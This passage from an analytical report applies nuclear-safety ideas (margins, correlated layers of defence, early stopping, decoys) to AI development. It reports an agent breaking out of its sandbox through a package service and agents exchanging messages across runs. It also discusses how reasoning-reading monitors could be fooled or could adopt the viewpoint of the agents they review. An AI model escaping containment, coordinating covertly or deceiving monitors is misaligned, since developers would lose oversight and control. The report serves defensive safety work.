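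P(Xₜ = 0 | Fₜ)

This is the probability that the system is unavailable, given what they know. But if an event at some later time T reveals a failure mode that nobody had discovered, nothing in Fₜ describes that event, so the probability that the system will fail at T is undefined. Wortman and Kee conclude that quantitative analysis always overstates protection, and that engineers need safety margins and several layers of defence.

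In December 1995, a reactor at the South Texas Project nuclear plant had enough design margin to tolerate a fault whose cause no designer had foreseen. The reactor shut down automatically, but three of its 57 control rods stopped just short of the bottom of the core. Radiation had made some of the fuel assemblies prone to buckling. The routine test had missed the problem because it timed each rod only until the rod began to brake, and these rods stuck after that point. Investigators calculated that the last few inches of the fall contributed very little to control of the reactor.

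The example supports the case for margins, but it also shows why calculation is useful, because engineers could judge the margin adequate only by working out how much control the rods had lost. Wortman and Kee's broader conclusion is too strong as well. They acknowledge that the failure rates used in risk analysis can include failures from unexpected causes. If a pump has failed ten times in a thousand years of operation, that rate covers every cause, whether or not anyone listed it, and the same is true of a total failure rate taken from past rocket launches. But engineers cannot estimate the probability of a particular mechanism that nobody has thought of. The objection has more force for an AI catastrophe, because there is no record from which to calculate a total failure rate.

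An analyst may still need numbers. A developer with money for only one repair must compare the benefit of spending it on pathway A with that of spending it on pathway C. A developer that keeps running its systems without giving a reserve for unlisted risks has in effect assumed that those risks fit within its risk limit. If it states a figure for them, other people can challenge that figure.

Epstein takes a position between the two in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. He considers the numerical results of large nuclear risk models highly suspect, and the models too big for anyone to review. He still thinks building them is useful, because analysts learn about a system as they assign values and question them. He recommends that organisations repeat the exercise to prepare people for events that no procedure covers. This is a good argument for having the developer's own staff do the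 tracing, but it doesn't help them decide whether to switch a system off. Regulators can combine the approaches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers risk estimates alongside margins and layers of defence, and does not base decisions on the estimates alone.

### Layers that can fail together

Some safeguards can stop a failure even if nobody has identified its cause. If three independent layers each have a 10% chance of failing to stop an unfamiliar kind of attack, all three fail in 0.1% of cases. This figure depends heavily on the layers being independent. If there is also a 5% chance that the attack exploits a weakness all three share, the chance of failure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times as high. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to about 5.0%.

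In July, an agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment for a single run. OpenAI's network controls stopped it at first, but it then reached the internet through the package service. Agents were already using that service to exchange messages, so the same service undermined both the separation between runs and the barrier to the outside world.

OpenAI's new design puts separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider computer cluster, and isolates, restricts or replaces the services that agents can reach. This removes the most obvious shared weakness. Others may remain in the monitoring, much of which depends on AI models reading the written reasoning of other AI models. If a model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else, it could weaken oversight of training, testing and internal use at once. METR's experience with reviewing agents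 suggests that monitors could also fail together by adopting the viewpoint of those they review.

A developer should ask what could defeat several layers of protection together before it counts how many it has. The layers Anthropic planned in 2024 against misuse by customers included one set of automated classifiers that checks conversations as they happen and another that checks them afterwards. A disguised request that neither set recognises would get past both. The same disguise would not necessarily defeat access controls, another planned layer, because they depend on who the user is and how they intend to use the model.

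### Limits on scale

Limiting how many agents can interact reduces the damage from many kinds of cooperation. In the earlier example, where a break-in needs four discoveries, 1,200 agents that shared what they found were almost certain to succeed. If they worked in 120 separate groups of ten, each group would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance, and the chance that any group succeeded would be about 1%. With 12 groups of 100, each group would have a 16% chance, so the groups must be small.

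A limit on the size of agent groups fails if the groups can find one another. In July, agents used public websites to share data and tools with other runs, and separate groups with internet access could do the same. The limit therefore works only if the groups are also somewhat isolated, though a single failed barrier does less damage when groups are small.

Limiting how long each agent can work may also help. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. But OpenAI gave its agents large budgets to find out the most its models could do, and a tight limit could hide an ability that the company needs to know about.

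### Stopping early

Stopping early requires only a sign that something is wrong. The first sign is worth taking seriously because a minor failure can be an early form of a serious one. Epstein cites Herb Hecht's study of failures in well-tested software. Every program that failed when three rare conditions coincided also failed with two, though perhaps less severely, and three-quarters of those that failed with two also failed with one. Epstein believes the same is true of industrial plants, but the evidence comes from software.

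OpenAI has changed its rule for ambiguous signs. When the safety, security and research teams receive a severe alert, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff had let the run continue after an alert.

This will cause unnecessary pauses, but they can be worth the cost. In an invented example, a $200,000 pause that would prevent a $50 million break-in pays for itself whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 0.4%. OpenAI has accepted a much larger interruption. It paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

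Developers can't stop a new kind of failure early if it triggers no alert. Decoys reduce this danger because they can work even when developers don't know what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake copies of its models' weights, the files that contain a trained model. No legitimate task should touch a fake copy, so any attempt to open one is suspicious.

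Response speed is another limit. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have up to 30 minutes to decide how to respond. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over the two and a half days of its attack, or almost 300 an hour. A pause after an hour would have prevented most of that attack, but would be too late for a catastrophe that needs only one action.

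The company also has to know everywhere the model is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of internal models behind the attack had stopped. They later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.
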